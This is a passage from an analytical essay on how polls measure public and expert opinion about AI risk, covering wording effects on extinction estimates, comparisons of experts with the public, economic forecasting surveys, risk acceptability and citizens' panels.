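The margin of error does not cover errors caused by traits that the weights leave out, such as experience with AI. In February 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 63% of Americans had used AI and 23% used it regularly. If regular users made up 35% of an online panel instead of 23%, and 30% of them were worried about AI compared with 50% of everyone else, the panel would show 43% worried instead of the correct 45.4%. An error of two or three points matters little for most purposes and is smaller than the differences that wording can produce.

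### Worry, probability and priority

Pollsters ask some people how worried they are about AI, others how likely a catastrophe is, and others how important AI is compared with their other concerns. The figures below come from Pew, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, and Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, which reports a poll by the magazine The Argument.

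| Poll | Respondents | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | 3,488 US adults | Feelings about the increased use of AI in daily life | 52% more concerned than excited, 9% more excited, 37% equally both |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Americans | AI as a potential threat to human survival | 73% concerned |
| YouGov, September 2026 | Americans | AI causing the end of humanity | 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives concerned |
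| Jain, May–June 2026 | 3,008 registered US voters | Human extinction because of AI | 27% think it likely |
| Jain, same poll | The same voters | Their two most important issues | 6% include AI |

Americans' general concern about AI has been steady since 2023, while their concern about extinction fell and then rose again. According to Pew Research Center, the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023 and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. In 2023, YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were about the possibility of AI ending the human race, and 46% were either very concerned (19%) or somewhat concerned (27%). MarketingProfs reports that the total had fallen to 36% of 1,110 adults by the end of 2024. According to YouGov, it rose again during 2025.

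The recent growth in fear that AI will end humanity has come from one side of politics. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about this, so a sample with too many liberals would still have given nearly the right result. Replacing conservatives with liberals in 10% of the sample would have moved the result by only 0.3 points. With the 2026 figures, the same replacement would move it by 1.7 points, so pollsters now need to weight by political ideology.

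Britons have also become more worried about AI, according to YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* (September 2026). That month, YouGov asked Britons whether AI ending all human life was a realistic or unrealistic prospect (*Do you think the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human*, 2026). Someone who puts the chance at 1% could reasonably choose either answer, so the answers can't be converted into a probability. Despite this worry, about half of Britons use AI every week, YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* found in October.

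Headlines can blur these differences further. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) describes respondents as afraid. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), apparently about the same poll, describes about two thirds as warning of a moderate risk. People can see a moderate risk of something without fearing it much.

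Fewer pollsters ask for a numerical probability. In an earlier American survey by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 15%, but the most common answer was about 1%. Words such as "likely" are no easier to interpret. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris about an interview in which Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI and put the chance of extinction at perhaps 15%. Most experts in the 2022 tournament would have found that figure alarming.

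Poll results vary most on questions about priority. In July 2023, 70% of US voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but respondents to such a question can call any number of things a priority. When The Argument's pollsters made voters choose two issues, 6% chose AI. At the end of 2025, about 0.6% of Americans named computers or advancing technology as the single most important problem facing the country.

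In Jain's figures, voters who expect extinction are only slightly more likely than others, if at all, to put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two, so only about 2% of voters both thought it likely and included AI. That is roughly 7% of those who expect extinction, compared with about 5% of everyone else, a difference small enough to come from rounding. Either most voters who say they expect extinction do not believe it in the way they believe that prices are rising, or they think that nothing they vote for would change it.

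### Five per cent or one in 15 million

The most striking evidence on wording comes from a survey by the team behind the 2022 existential risk tournament. The team recruited 912 college graduates on Prolific, a website where people take paid surveys. The tournament's report calls these respondents the public, though they were more educated than the public as a whole.

The team first asked them for the probability of several disasters as a percentage. Their answers fell between those of the superforecasters and the experts, and Karger wondered at first whether the tournament had been necessary. In a follow-up survey, the team showed people from the same sample ten known probabilities, including 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails, 1 in 300,000 for dying from lightning in a lifetime, and 1 in 10 million for a newborn baby becoming US president. Respondents then filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance"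 of each disaster.

| Event by 2100 | Median when asked for a percentage | Median when asked for 1 in X, after the examples | First answer ÷ second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The team changed the answer format and the examples at the same time, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. Separating them would require one group that gives percentages after seeing the examples and another that fills in "1 in X" without seeing them.

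The examples probably account for much of the change. The team later repeated the survey without the least likely examples, and several respondents chose the lowest probability still on the list. They may have been using the lowest number to mean "extremely unlikely", in which case their answer would be 1 in 300,000 or 1 in 10 million depending on where the list ended.

The format may have pushed answers in the same direction. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports that people generally see a 5% chance as less risky than a 1 in 20 chance, though the two are equal. They would therefore need a lower probability in the 1-in-X format to express the same unease. This effect would have to be enormous to explain a factor of 750,000 by itself.

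Small probabilities are especially sensitive because people who answer in percentages tend to use whole numbers. Someone who believes a risk is 1 in 10,000 but writes down 1% overstates it a hundredfold, whereas rounding 50.4% to 50% changes almost nothing. Errors near zero also cannot cancel out, because nobody can answer below 0%. If 95 people in 100 put a risk at one in a million and the other five misunderstand the scale and answer 20%, the mean is 1%. The median would stay at one in a million, so careless answers from a few people cannot explain why the medians moved in the experiment.

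People also have little practice estimating the likelihood of rare events. In the interview, Karger asked Luisa Rodriguez for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting. She first guessed less than one in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she changed her answer to about one in 70,000, close to the correct figure of roughly one in 50,000. Karger's colleagues have begun testing whether such examples generally improve estimates on questions with known answers.

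The true probability of extinction is unknown, but there is reason to doubt the lower figures. Experts and superforecasters both put the chance of extinction from asteroids and other natural causes by 2100 at about 0.004%, or 1 in 25,000. An estimate of 1 in 15 million for extinction from all causes is 600 times lower, and the respondents are unlikely to have had evidence that natural risks are that small. The 5% figure is hardly more trustworthy, since the same people gave a different answer when the question changed.

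The percentage a poll reports for extinction is therefore better evidence of how people rank and feel about the risk than of how large it is. Comparisons between polls are still useful if the wording stays the same. If a national median rose from 2% to 4% between two identical surveys, people would have become more worried, but the rise would not be evidence that the danger had doubled.

### Whether experts react in the same way

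When Karger spoke to Rodriguez and Harris in 2024, his team had not repeated the experiment with experts or superforecasters. The effect is probably smaller for both, because most of the experts had already formed a view and superforecasters have practice in stating probabilities. But a much smaller effect could still matter. If the 1-in-X format lowered the AI experts' median by a factor of only 1,000, the median would fall from 3% to about 1 in 33,000.

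The tournament's background material on AI may also have anchored participants' answers. It listed seven earlier estimates of the risk, four of which were exactly 5%. That could have discouraged some participants from giving answers as high as 30% or as low as 0.001%.

Wording has affected AI researchers' answers to other questions. Asking for a date instead of a probability shifted their timelines in the 2023 survey, and *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a similar effect on every prediction question in the first AI Impacts survey. Those experiments were about dates, and the AI Impacts questions on extinction varied in what they asked about but kept the same units for the answer. Nobody has yet published a direct test of whether changing the units shifts experts' extinction estimates, though it would take only a few minutes of their time.

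### Comparing the public with experts

In April 2025, Pew published a comparison of American adults and 1,013 AI experts, based on surveys from the second half of 2024. Pew drew its experts from U.S. residents who had written papers for, or presented at, AI conferences in 2023 and 2024. There is no list of all AI experts to weight them against, so the expert results describe only those who answered.

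Of the experts, 47% were more excited than concerned about AI and 15% were more concerned than excited. Among the public, the figures were 11% and 51%. Over the next 20 years, 56% of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 17% of the public. Pew drew its experts from conference speakers who have built careers on AI, so their enthusiasm is not surprising. They may still be right about its effects, but neither group is a neutral standard for judging the other.

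The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asked a similar question in 2026, and 57.5% of its experts expected a positive effect. This almost matches Pew's figure for experts, although the panel recruited many economists and policy staff. In the panel's public group, 42% expected a positive effect, 25 points more than in Pew's poll. Overall concern in Pew's polls barely changed between 2024 and 2026, so a shift in opinion probably doesn't explain much of the gap. Differences in the answer options could explain some of it. The rest may come from the panel's practised public group, which may favour AI more than the general public does, even after weighting.

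In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) asked 120 AI experts and 400 registered US voters to rate how likely and how damaging 18 scenarios would be, from loss of privacy to the collapse of civilisation. Voters gave higher ratings than experts on both, and the gap was wider for damage. Both groups rated existential disasters as less likely than economic and ethical harms but much more damaging. Voters were especially worried about misuse, such as terrorists using AI weapons, and wanted slower development.

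The researchers recruited the experts from authors at three leading machine-learning conferences. They emailed 8,000 authors and offered $50 for ten minutes, but only 120 (1.5%) agreed to take part. With so few responses, the views of the whole profession could, in the worst case, be almost anything. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings alone cannot show whether experts were complacent or voters alarmist.

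Whether the public appears more worried than experts depends on which experts researchers choose and how they ask. In Rethink Priorities' survey, the public's median estimate for extinction was 15%, three times the AI Impacts figure for machine-learning researchers. In the tournament team's survey, the public's estimate was 2%, slightly below the AI experts' 3%.

### An audience that chose itself

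Opinion can look different when people choose whether to join the sample, as the Harvard event in March 2026 shows. The university publicised the talk mainly to its Faculty of Arts and Sciences and to a bookshop's mailing list. In the matched sample of 89 people described by Kestin and Soares, half worked outside academia, 15% were retired and only four people were undergraduates. Nearly half had heard or read a great deal about the subject or considered themselves experts.

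Before the talk, 57% of respondents put the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 40% or more. If 20% of the people invited held that view, they would have to have been about five times as likely as the others to attend and fill in both surveys. As with the surveys of AI researchers, weighting by age and sex could not correct for this difference in participation.

The answer format may also have raised the figures. Attendees chose among seven ranges, from "under 5%" to "above 95%". Many people take the middle of a scale as the normal answer, and the middle range here was 40–60%. The researchers' median of 5% is at the edge of the lowest range, which would have to cover both someone who believed one in a million and someone who believed 4%. Kestin and Soares did not test other ranges, so the size of any such effect is unknown.

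After a talk and discussion lasting about an hour, the median answer moved up one range, to 60–80%, and the estimated mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 35 people who changed their answers, 29 raised them. The change depended heavily on prior knowledge. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. Some people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, although the survey was anonymous.

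A national sample contains many more newcomers than this audience did. Newcomers' estimates here moved by 12 points on average in an hour, and a talk by a sceptic might have moved them the other way. Many answers in a national poll are therefore probably first thoughts, which the poll can measure accurately but which may change quickly after a frightening incident or a persuasive speech.

### What respondents can see around them

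Polls can sometimes produce good forecasts from people with no special expertise, as Rothschild and Wolfers found when voters were asked who they expected to win an election. This works because an election result is the sum of individual votes, and each respondent can learn how a few friends and relatives plan to vote. Different respondents know about different voters, so a poll combines their information.

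Job loss comes closest to this among AI's possible harms. The Quinnipiac University Poll of March 2026, also titled *The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, found that seven in ten Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. But in YouGov's survey at the end of 2024, 72% were not concerned about losing their own job or hours to AI. These answers can both be right, because if AI removed 10% of jobs, the total would fall but nine in ten workers would keep theirs.

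The question about respondents' own jobs is more promising for forecasting. If every worker in a representative sample gave the chance of losing their job to AI within a year, the average would estimate the national rate. For example, if 900 workers answered 1% and 100 answered 20%, the average would be 2.9%. For this question, the sample does have to match the workforce, because a panel full of programmers would report the prospects of programmers. YouGov already asks American workers twice a year how worried they are about their own jobs being automated, and Our World in Data publishes the trend. Pollsters could easily ask for a probability as well.

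There is some sign that people use different information to answer questions about extinction and about jobs in their own industry. Between March 2025 and YouGov's next poll on the subject that year, concern about extinction rose while the share who expected AI to cut jobs in their own industry fell. If both answers came only from a general mood about AI, they should have moved together. People may have judged the effect on jobs from what they saw at work and the risk of extinction from the news.

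Workers know whether they and their colleagues use AI, so they can help forecast how fast it spreads at work. They know less about why someone lost a job, since an employer may blame AI for cuts it wanted anyway, or never mention it. They also cannot see the jobs that companies decide not to advertise. CBS News found that younger Americans were somewhat less likely than older ones to expect AI to reduce jobs, and suggested that younger people know the technology better. Familiarity might have improved their judgement, or they might be more hopeful about a tool they like.

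Scams also happen to individuals, whose families hear about them, so asking respondents about people they know could make a poll much more precise. Suppose 2% of adults lose money to an AI-assisted scam each year. A random sample of 1,000 people reporting only their own losses would have a margin of error of about 0.9 points. If each also reported accurately on 20 different acquaintances, the margin for those 20,000 people would be about 0.2 points. In practice the gain would be smaller, because friends resemble one another, victims keep quiet out of embarrassment, and few can tell whether the caller was a cloned voice or a human impostor.

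AI companions are harder to observe. A parent may not know that a teenager talks to one every night, and adults may hide their use from friends. People can report their own use, but they cannot easily tell whether a companion made a lonely friend lonelier or the friend turned to it because they were already lonely. Two thirds of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's public group expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships. This reflects their fears, and perhaps some changes they have noticed, but it is weak evidence about whether AI causes those changes.

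People's general opinion of AI can affect their answers even to questions about their own lives. According to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026), 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, 11 points more than a year earlier. Bad experiences and a year of bad news may both have contributed to that rise. Pollsters could separate the two by first asking respondents how AI had affected them so far, and then what they expected.

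None of this helps with predicting extinction from AI. Extinction is not the sum of small events that respondents can already see, and nobody has an acquaintance whose experience shows whether an AI system will escape human control in 2040. Most people get their information from the same films, headlines and public figures, so they share the same errors, and a larger sample does not cancel them out. In YouGov's 2024 survey, 49% of people who claimed to know a great deal about AI were concerned about extinction, compared with 36% of all respondents, but their knowledge also comes mostly from public sources.

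Poll respondents' local knowledge is of little use even for some AI risks far less severe than extinction. If an AI-driven accident killed 50 Americans, and each victim had 20 close acquaintances, about 1,000 people out of some 340 million would know a victim. A poll of 1,000 adults would probably include none of those acquaintances.

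## Asking the public which risks and policies it accepts

Deciding what to do about a dangerous technology requires estimating the danger and judging how much of it is worth accepting for which benefits. Adding members of the public to a forecasting panel has done little to improve the estimate, but there is a separate argument for asking a representative sample to make the judgement.

### Probability and acceptability

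Suppose a government must decide whether to permit a new kind of AI system, and its advisers put the chance of a disaster at 1%. An official who would accept a 2% chance in exchange for much better medicine would permit it, while one who would accept at most 0.1% would refuse. The two can agree on every fact, so better forecasting will not settle their dispute.

Knowing how AI systems work helps people estimate whether a risk is 1%, but it doesn't help them decide how many extra years of life would make up for that risk, or whether a small risk to everyone is worse than a large risk to a few. AI engineers are no more expert on those questions than other citizens, and their views may be unusual, since they may gain more from the technology than most people do.

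In medicine, a surgeon explains the odds, and the patient, who will live with the result, decides whether the operation is worth it. People at risk from AI mostly cannot refuse that risk. In IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, experts judged AI users and the public the most vulnerable to AI risks, but placed the main responsibility on developers, governments, regulators and standards bodies. If the people who bear a risk have a claim to be heard about it, officials should ask good forecasters how likely the harm is, and ask a cross-section of those at risk how much risk is acceptable.

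Research on how people perceive risk supports treating these as different questions. In the late 1970s, the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked several groups to rate the risk of 30 activities and technologies. Students and members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, rated nuclear power the riskiest, while experts ranked it 20th. Yet both lay groups thought nuclear power killed fewer people in an ordinary year than anything else on the list. They were worried about rare disasters and about an unfamiliar danger they had not chosen, so correcting their estimates of annual deaths would have changed their ratings little.

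### Objections

Facts and values are hard to separate. Slovic gives the example of American coal mining between 1950 and 1970, when accidental deaths fell per ton of coal but rose slightly per miner. Whether mining became safer depends on which measure matters, and that is a value judgment. In AI, the 2022 tournament defined a catastrophe purely by the number of deaths. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if current practices continue. A catastrophe in that study could mean a million deaths, $100 billion of damage or the collapse of democratic norms, so writing the definition required deciding which losses are comparable.

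The US National Research Council changed its advice partly for this reason. In 1983 it urged government agencies to separate the scientific assessment of a risk from the decision about what to do. Its 1996 report, *Understanding Risk*, argued that affected people should take part from the start, including in deciding which harms to study. Under this approach, the public and forecasters still have different tasks, though they are less neatly separated. The public can help choose the outcomes, forecasters can estimate their probability, and the public can then judge whether that probability is acceptable.

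Preferences may also be shallow, with answers that depend on how a question is worded. In 2023, Rethink Priorities estimated that 51% of American adults supported a pause on AI research. When YouGov asked about a six-month pause, in a question that mentioned more than 1,000 technology leaders and their fear of "profound risks to society and humanity", 69% were in favour. Campaigners can exploit this sensitivity. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the weakest theme and jobs and children were the strongest. It recommends campaigning on these everyday concerns to create "policy demand" for regulation. A poll taken after a successful campaign would partly measure the campaign. That is a reason to give respondents information, time and explicit trade-offs, but a poor reason to use experts' preferences instead, because experts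 have no special authority on how to make those trade-offs.

The hardest objection is that national surveys exclude many of the people affected. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, so even a perfect sample of them leaves out most of those whom a global catastrophe would kill. Surveys in other countries can fix that, but nobody can survey future generations. If a majority of people alive today accepted some chance of extinction in return for longer lives, they would be risking other people's existence as well as their own. Public consent therefore cannot fully justify imposing such a risk. Refusing the risk is less troubling, although that could also harm future people if it delayed large benefits.

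### One questionnaire for economists and the public

Experts and the public may differ in what they expect or in what they want, and researchers need to ask the same people about both to tell which. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) did this between October 2025 and February 2026 for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Participants forecast the US economy, estimated the effects of six policies and stated which policies they supported.

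The organisers contacted 4,866 experts, and 147 of them (3%) finished the survey. Of these, they kept the 69 economists, 27 employees of AI companies and 25 policy researchers who met their criteria. Thirty-eight superforecasters and 401 members of the public also finished. The survey took eight hours on average, though members of the public, who were paid $30 or $40, probably spent less.

The economists who took part were younger, less cited and more often European than those invited. Karger and colleagues reweighted the responses by experience and continent, which mostly made little difference. The largest changes were in long-range forecasts of labour-force participation, the share of adults who work or are looking for work. Assuming rapid AI progress, the economists' median forecast for 2050 was 58% before reweighting and 55% after.

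The organisers recruited the public sample from a website for paid surveys and did not reweight it. Nearly two thirds of the sample were aged 25 to 44, compared with about a third of American adults. This difference matters mostly for the answers on policy.

Participants considered three scenarios for AI in 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. The average economist gave this a 14% chance and the average member of the public 18%.

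| Median forecast for 2050 | Economists | AI industry and policy staff | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual economic growth | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| The same, if AI progress is rapid | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| Labour-force participation (62% in early 2026) | 58.3% | 60% | 58.2% | 60% |
| The same, if AI progress is rapid | 55% | 54% | 54.6% | 57.7% |
| Share of wealth held by the richest tenth of households | 75% | 75% | 74.5% | 75% |
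| The same, if AI progress is rapid | 80% | 80% | 75% | 80% |

The groups' medians are close together. Even under rapid progress, all of them expected growth far below the 30% a year that some writers on AI discuss. Karger and colleagues suggest that the historical data shown beside each question may have anchored the answers, which would also have brought the groups' answers closer together.

### What the forecasters disagreed about

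People can reach different economic forecasts because they disagree about how fast AI will improve, or because they disagree about what a given improvement would do. Karger and colleagues separated these with a standard identity:

total variance = average variance within scenarios + variance between the scenarios' averages

They then divided each part into people's own uncertainty and disagreement between people. For the economists, this gives four shares.

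| Source of variance | Growth in 2030 | Labour-force participation in 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's uncertainty about the economy, given the scenario | 78.7% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about the economy, given the scenario | 16.1% | 39.7% |
| Each person's uncertainty about which scenario will occur | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will occur | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Disagreement about the speed of AI progress has so little effect on the economists' growth forecasts because their forecasts for 2030 were only about one percentage point higher with rapid progress than without it. If one economist gives rapid progress a 10% chance and another gives it 20%, their expected growth rates differ by about 0.1 percentage points.

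The calculation combines the slow and moderate scenarios, which hides some disagreement. A quarter of the economists gave slow progress a chance of 17% or less, and another quarter gave it 60% or more. But their median growth forecasts for the two scenarios, 2.0% and 2.6%, are so close that separating the scenarios would probably move only about 1% of the variance. Participants may also have interpreted the same scenario label differently. Karger and colleagues doubt that this explains much, because participants described broadly similar scenarios in their written reasons.

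Choosing panelists for their knowledge of AI therefore helps least with the largest disagreements. An engineer may know better than an economist whether rapid progress is coming, but most of the dispute is about how employers, workers and governments would respond to it. Each person's own uncertainty is larger still, and changing the panel's members would not remove it.

### Support for six policies

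Participants read a description of each policy, including how the government would pay for it. They then said whether it should be implemented, with "yes" meaning "with at most minor alterations".

| Policy | Economists | AI industry and policy staff | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining and career support for workers in industries at high risk of automation | 71.8% | 69.2% | 76.3% | 78.5% |
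| More generous unemployment insurance | 62.3% | 55.8% | 63.2% | 64.0% |
| Large federal programme to speed up AI | 55.8% | 34.6% | 21.1% | 44.6% |
| Universal basic income of $1,000 a month for adult citizens | 37.4% | 34.6% | 39.5% | 47.9% |
| Tax on AI companies' heavy electricity use | 30.5% | 42.3% | 44.7% | 55.2% |
| Guaranteed federal job at $15 an hour or more | 13.7% | 34.6% | 28.9% | 57.1% |

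Retraining was the most popular policy in every group, so the public wants broader measures in addition to targeted ones. The gap between the public and economists on basic income is also smaller than it may seem, since just under half of the public supported it and economists were almost evenly divided, with 38.2% against.

The groups differ most on the job guarantee, and the experts disagree among themselves. AI industry and policy staff were about two and a half times as likely as economists to support the guarantee, although the figure for AI staff is based on 52 respondents and has a margin of error of about 13 points.

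The public group's youth could explain only a small part of its support for guaranteed jobs. If 65% of people aged 25 to 44 supported them and 45% of everyone else did, the sample would show about 58% support. A sample with the population's age mix would show about 52%, still almost four times the economists' figure.

### Does the forecast gap explain the policy gap?

The public favoured guaranteed jobs more than economists did, even though it expected fewer job losses. Its median forecast for labour-force participation in 2050 was 60%, compared with the economists' 58.3%, so this difference in forecasts does not explain the public's greater support. Karger and colleagues also call the policy gap disproportionate to the differences in economic forecasts.

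People may instead disagree about what the policy would achieve. The median economist expected a job guarantee to raise participation in 2030 by 1 percentage point, the median member of the public expected 2 points, and superforecasters expected 1.7. Support for the policy was 15 percentage points higher among superforecasters than among economists. If their more optimistic forecast explained that whole difference, each extra point of expected participation would add about 22 points of support. The public's forecast was one point higher than the economists', so it would explain about half of the 43-point gap in support between them.

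Half is probably far too high. The AI industry and policy staff expected an increase of 1.1 points, almost the same as the economists, but their support was 21 points higher. Superforecasters' forecasts were close to the public's, but their support was 28 points lower. The connection between forecasts and support is also weak for basic income. Economists expected it to lower participation by 2 points and superforecasters expected it to do so by 1, yet their support differed by only 2 points. Comparing individuals within each group would be a better test than comparing four medians.

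Values may not explain all of the remaining disagreement. Participants forecast the policies' effects on growth and labour-force participation, but not other effects, such as whether the guaranteed jobs would be useful. One economist dismissed the jobs as "expensive make-work", which is partly a factual claim. Cost is another possible source of disagreement. In the survey's description, a 0.5% sales tax funds the guarantee. Judging by the revenue the survey assumes for the AI programme's tax, this would raise roughly $86 billion a year. At $15 an hour, that pays the wages of about 2.7 million full-time workers, or 1% of the population aged 16 and over, with nothing left for benefits or materials. If participation rose by the 2 points the public expected, the tax would have to be at least twice as high, and some supporters might change their minds.

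The questionnaire could have separated forecasts from values better by asking whether respondents would support each policy under each scenario. Someone who wants guaranteed jobs only if AI progress is rapid and an opponent who thinks rapid progress is unlikely disagree mainly about the forecast. Someone who wants guaranteed jobs in every scenario disagrees with that opponent about what the government should do.

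### How much catastrophic risk people accept

The economic study asked about policies, not about how large a risk of disaster people would tolerate. Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, reports a survey that asked 933 Australians about that risk. The University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026) dates the survey's technical report to November 2025. The questions below follow Noetel's paraphrases.

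| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Should AI meet or exceed the safety standards of commercial aviation? | 94% expect it to |
| Would you support a 10-year delay in advanced AI to cut catastrophic risk from 5% to 0.5%? | 80% would |
| Would you support a 50-year delay? | A majority would |
| Would you accept a 1% catastrophic risk in exchange for solving climate change and extending lifespans by 20 years? | Half would not |
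| Should the government put managing risks or driving innovation first? | 72% chose managing risks |

The aviation result is the weakest evidence of what people would accept, because respondents give up nothing by agreeing and few people would ask for AI to be less safe than a plane. The headline's multiple of 4,000 also depends heavily on the forecasts. The superforecasters' medians from the 2022 tournament give almost the same number. A 0.38% chance of losing 8 billion people and a 2% chance of losing a tenth of them come to about 46 million expected deaths by 2100, or 620,000 a year, compared with about 150 a year in commercial aviation. But the 1 in 30 million chance that college graduates gave for extinction from AI implies fewer than four expected deaths a year, which would make AI safer than flying. Whether AI meets the public's safety standard therefore depends on whose forecast is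 used, even if the standard stays the same.

The question about a 10-year delay is better because it states a trade-off, with the delay reducing the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. If a catastrophe means the death of a tenth of humanity, that reduction prevents 36 million expected deaths. Counting only the deaths of people alive now, the delay is worthwhile unless advanced AI would have saved more than 3.6 million lives a year, about 6% of all deaths worldwide. If a catastrophe means extinction, the figure is 36 million a year, more than half of all deaths. Respondents who understood "catastrophe" differently were therefore answering very different questions. They also had to accept the stated reduction in risk, although nobody knows what a delay would achieve.

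The question about a 1% risk is the most useful one to combine with forecasts. The tournament's superforecasters gave a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, and its AI experts gave 12%. Both are above 1%, so if respondents had a similar event in mind, the half who would reject a 1% risk would reject this one whichever group is right. Which group is right could matter a great deal to people who would accept 1%, because some of them might tolerate 2% but not 12%.

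Surveyors could ask each person for the highest risk they would accept in return for a stated benefit. Officials could then compare the answers with any forecast, including later, better ones. Surveyors would need to test both percentages and the "1 in X" format, since the format may affect these answers as much as it affected the public's extinction estimates.

Noetel uses the results to argue for stronger regulation in Australia. The results show caution about AI, but a respondent who wants it to be very safe could favour a safety institute, mandatory audits or a ban. When forced to choose, 74% worried that the government would regulate AI too little and 26% that it would regulate too much, which suggests that most would prefer more regulation but doesn't show how much more.

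### Panels drawn by lot

A panel drawn by lot gives ordinary people more time to consider which risks and policies they accept. In a deliberative poll, developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, a random sample first answers a questionnaire. Participants then read a briefing that sets out competing arguments, discuss it in small groups with a moderator, and put questions to experts who disagree with one another. Afterward, they answer the questionnaire again. A citizens' assembly follows similar steps but usually ends with written recommendations.

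The change between the two questionnaires measures the effect of deliberation only if nothing else changed opinion in the meantime. Organisers can check for other influences with a control group that answers both questionnaires but doesn't take part in the deliberation. If support for a strict limit on AI rises from 40% to 55% among participants and from 40% to 46% in the control group, deliberation probably accounts for about 9 of the 15 points. The Harvard talk on extinction had before-and-after questionnaires but no control group, and it began with the case for one side.

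Most people decline these invitations, since a panel can take several weekends. Climate Assembly UK, a citizens' assembly in 2020, wrote to 30,000 households and received about 1,750 acceptances, or roughly 6%. It chose 110 members from those volunteers, matching them to the population on age, sex, education, ethnicity, region and whether they lived in a town or the countryside. It also matched them on concern about climate change, which a national poll had measured in the population.

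An AI panel could likewise match its volunteers to the population on how worried they are about AI, which surveys of AI researchers could not do. Matching on worry would not make the volunteers typical in other ways. For example, people who give up their weekends to discuss policy may trust institutions more than people who throw the invitation letter away.

In October 2023 Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a forum on AI chatbots with about 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. More participants considered AI's effects positive after the discussions than before. Majorities accepted chatbots that draw on a user's past conversations, provided the user knows about it. In November 2025 the lab and several technology companies held a similar forum on AI agents with people from the United States and India. Participants were more comfortable with agents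 doing low-stakes tasks than medical or financial ones, and wanted people to approve important decisions.

Those forums show that ordinary people can give conditional answers about products, which are more useful to a designer than general worry. But companies helped choose the subject and could ignore the results. Someone who thought a company should not build more capable systems at all could not say so by choosing between chatbot designs.

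During its presidency of the Council of the European Union, Belgium's government convened a panel of 60 residents, drawn by lot, to discuss the role of AI in Europe. They met over three weekends between February and April 2024. Even a perfectly random panel of this size would have a margin of error of about 13 points on a yes-or-no question, so the panel's reasons and proposals were more valuable than its votes. The panel had little chance of influencing the AI Act, Europe's main AI law, because negotiators had agreed on it in December 2023 and the European Parliament approved it in March, while the residents were still meeting.
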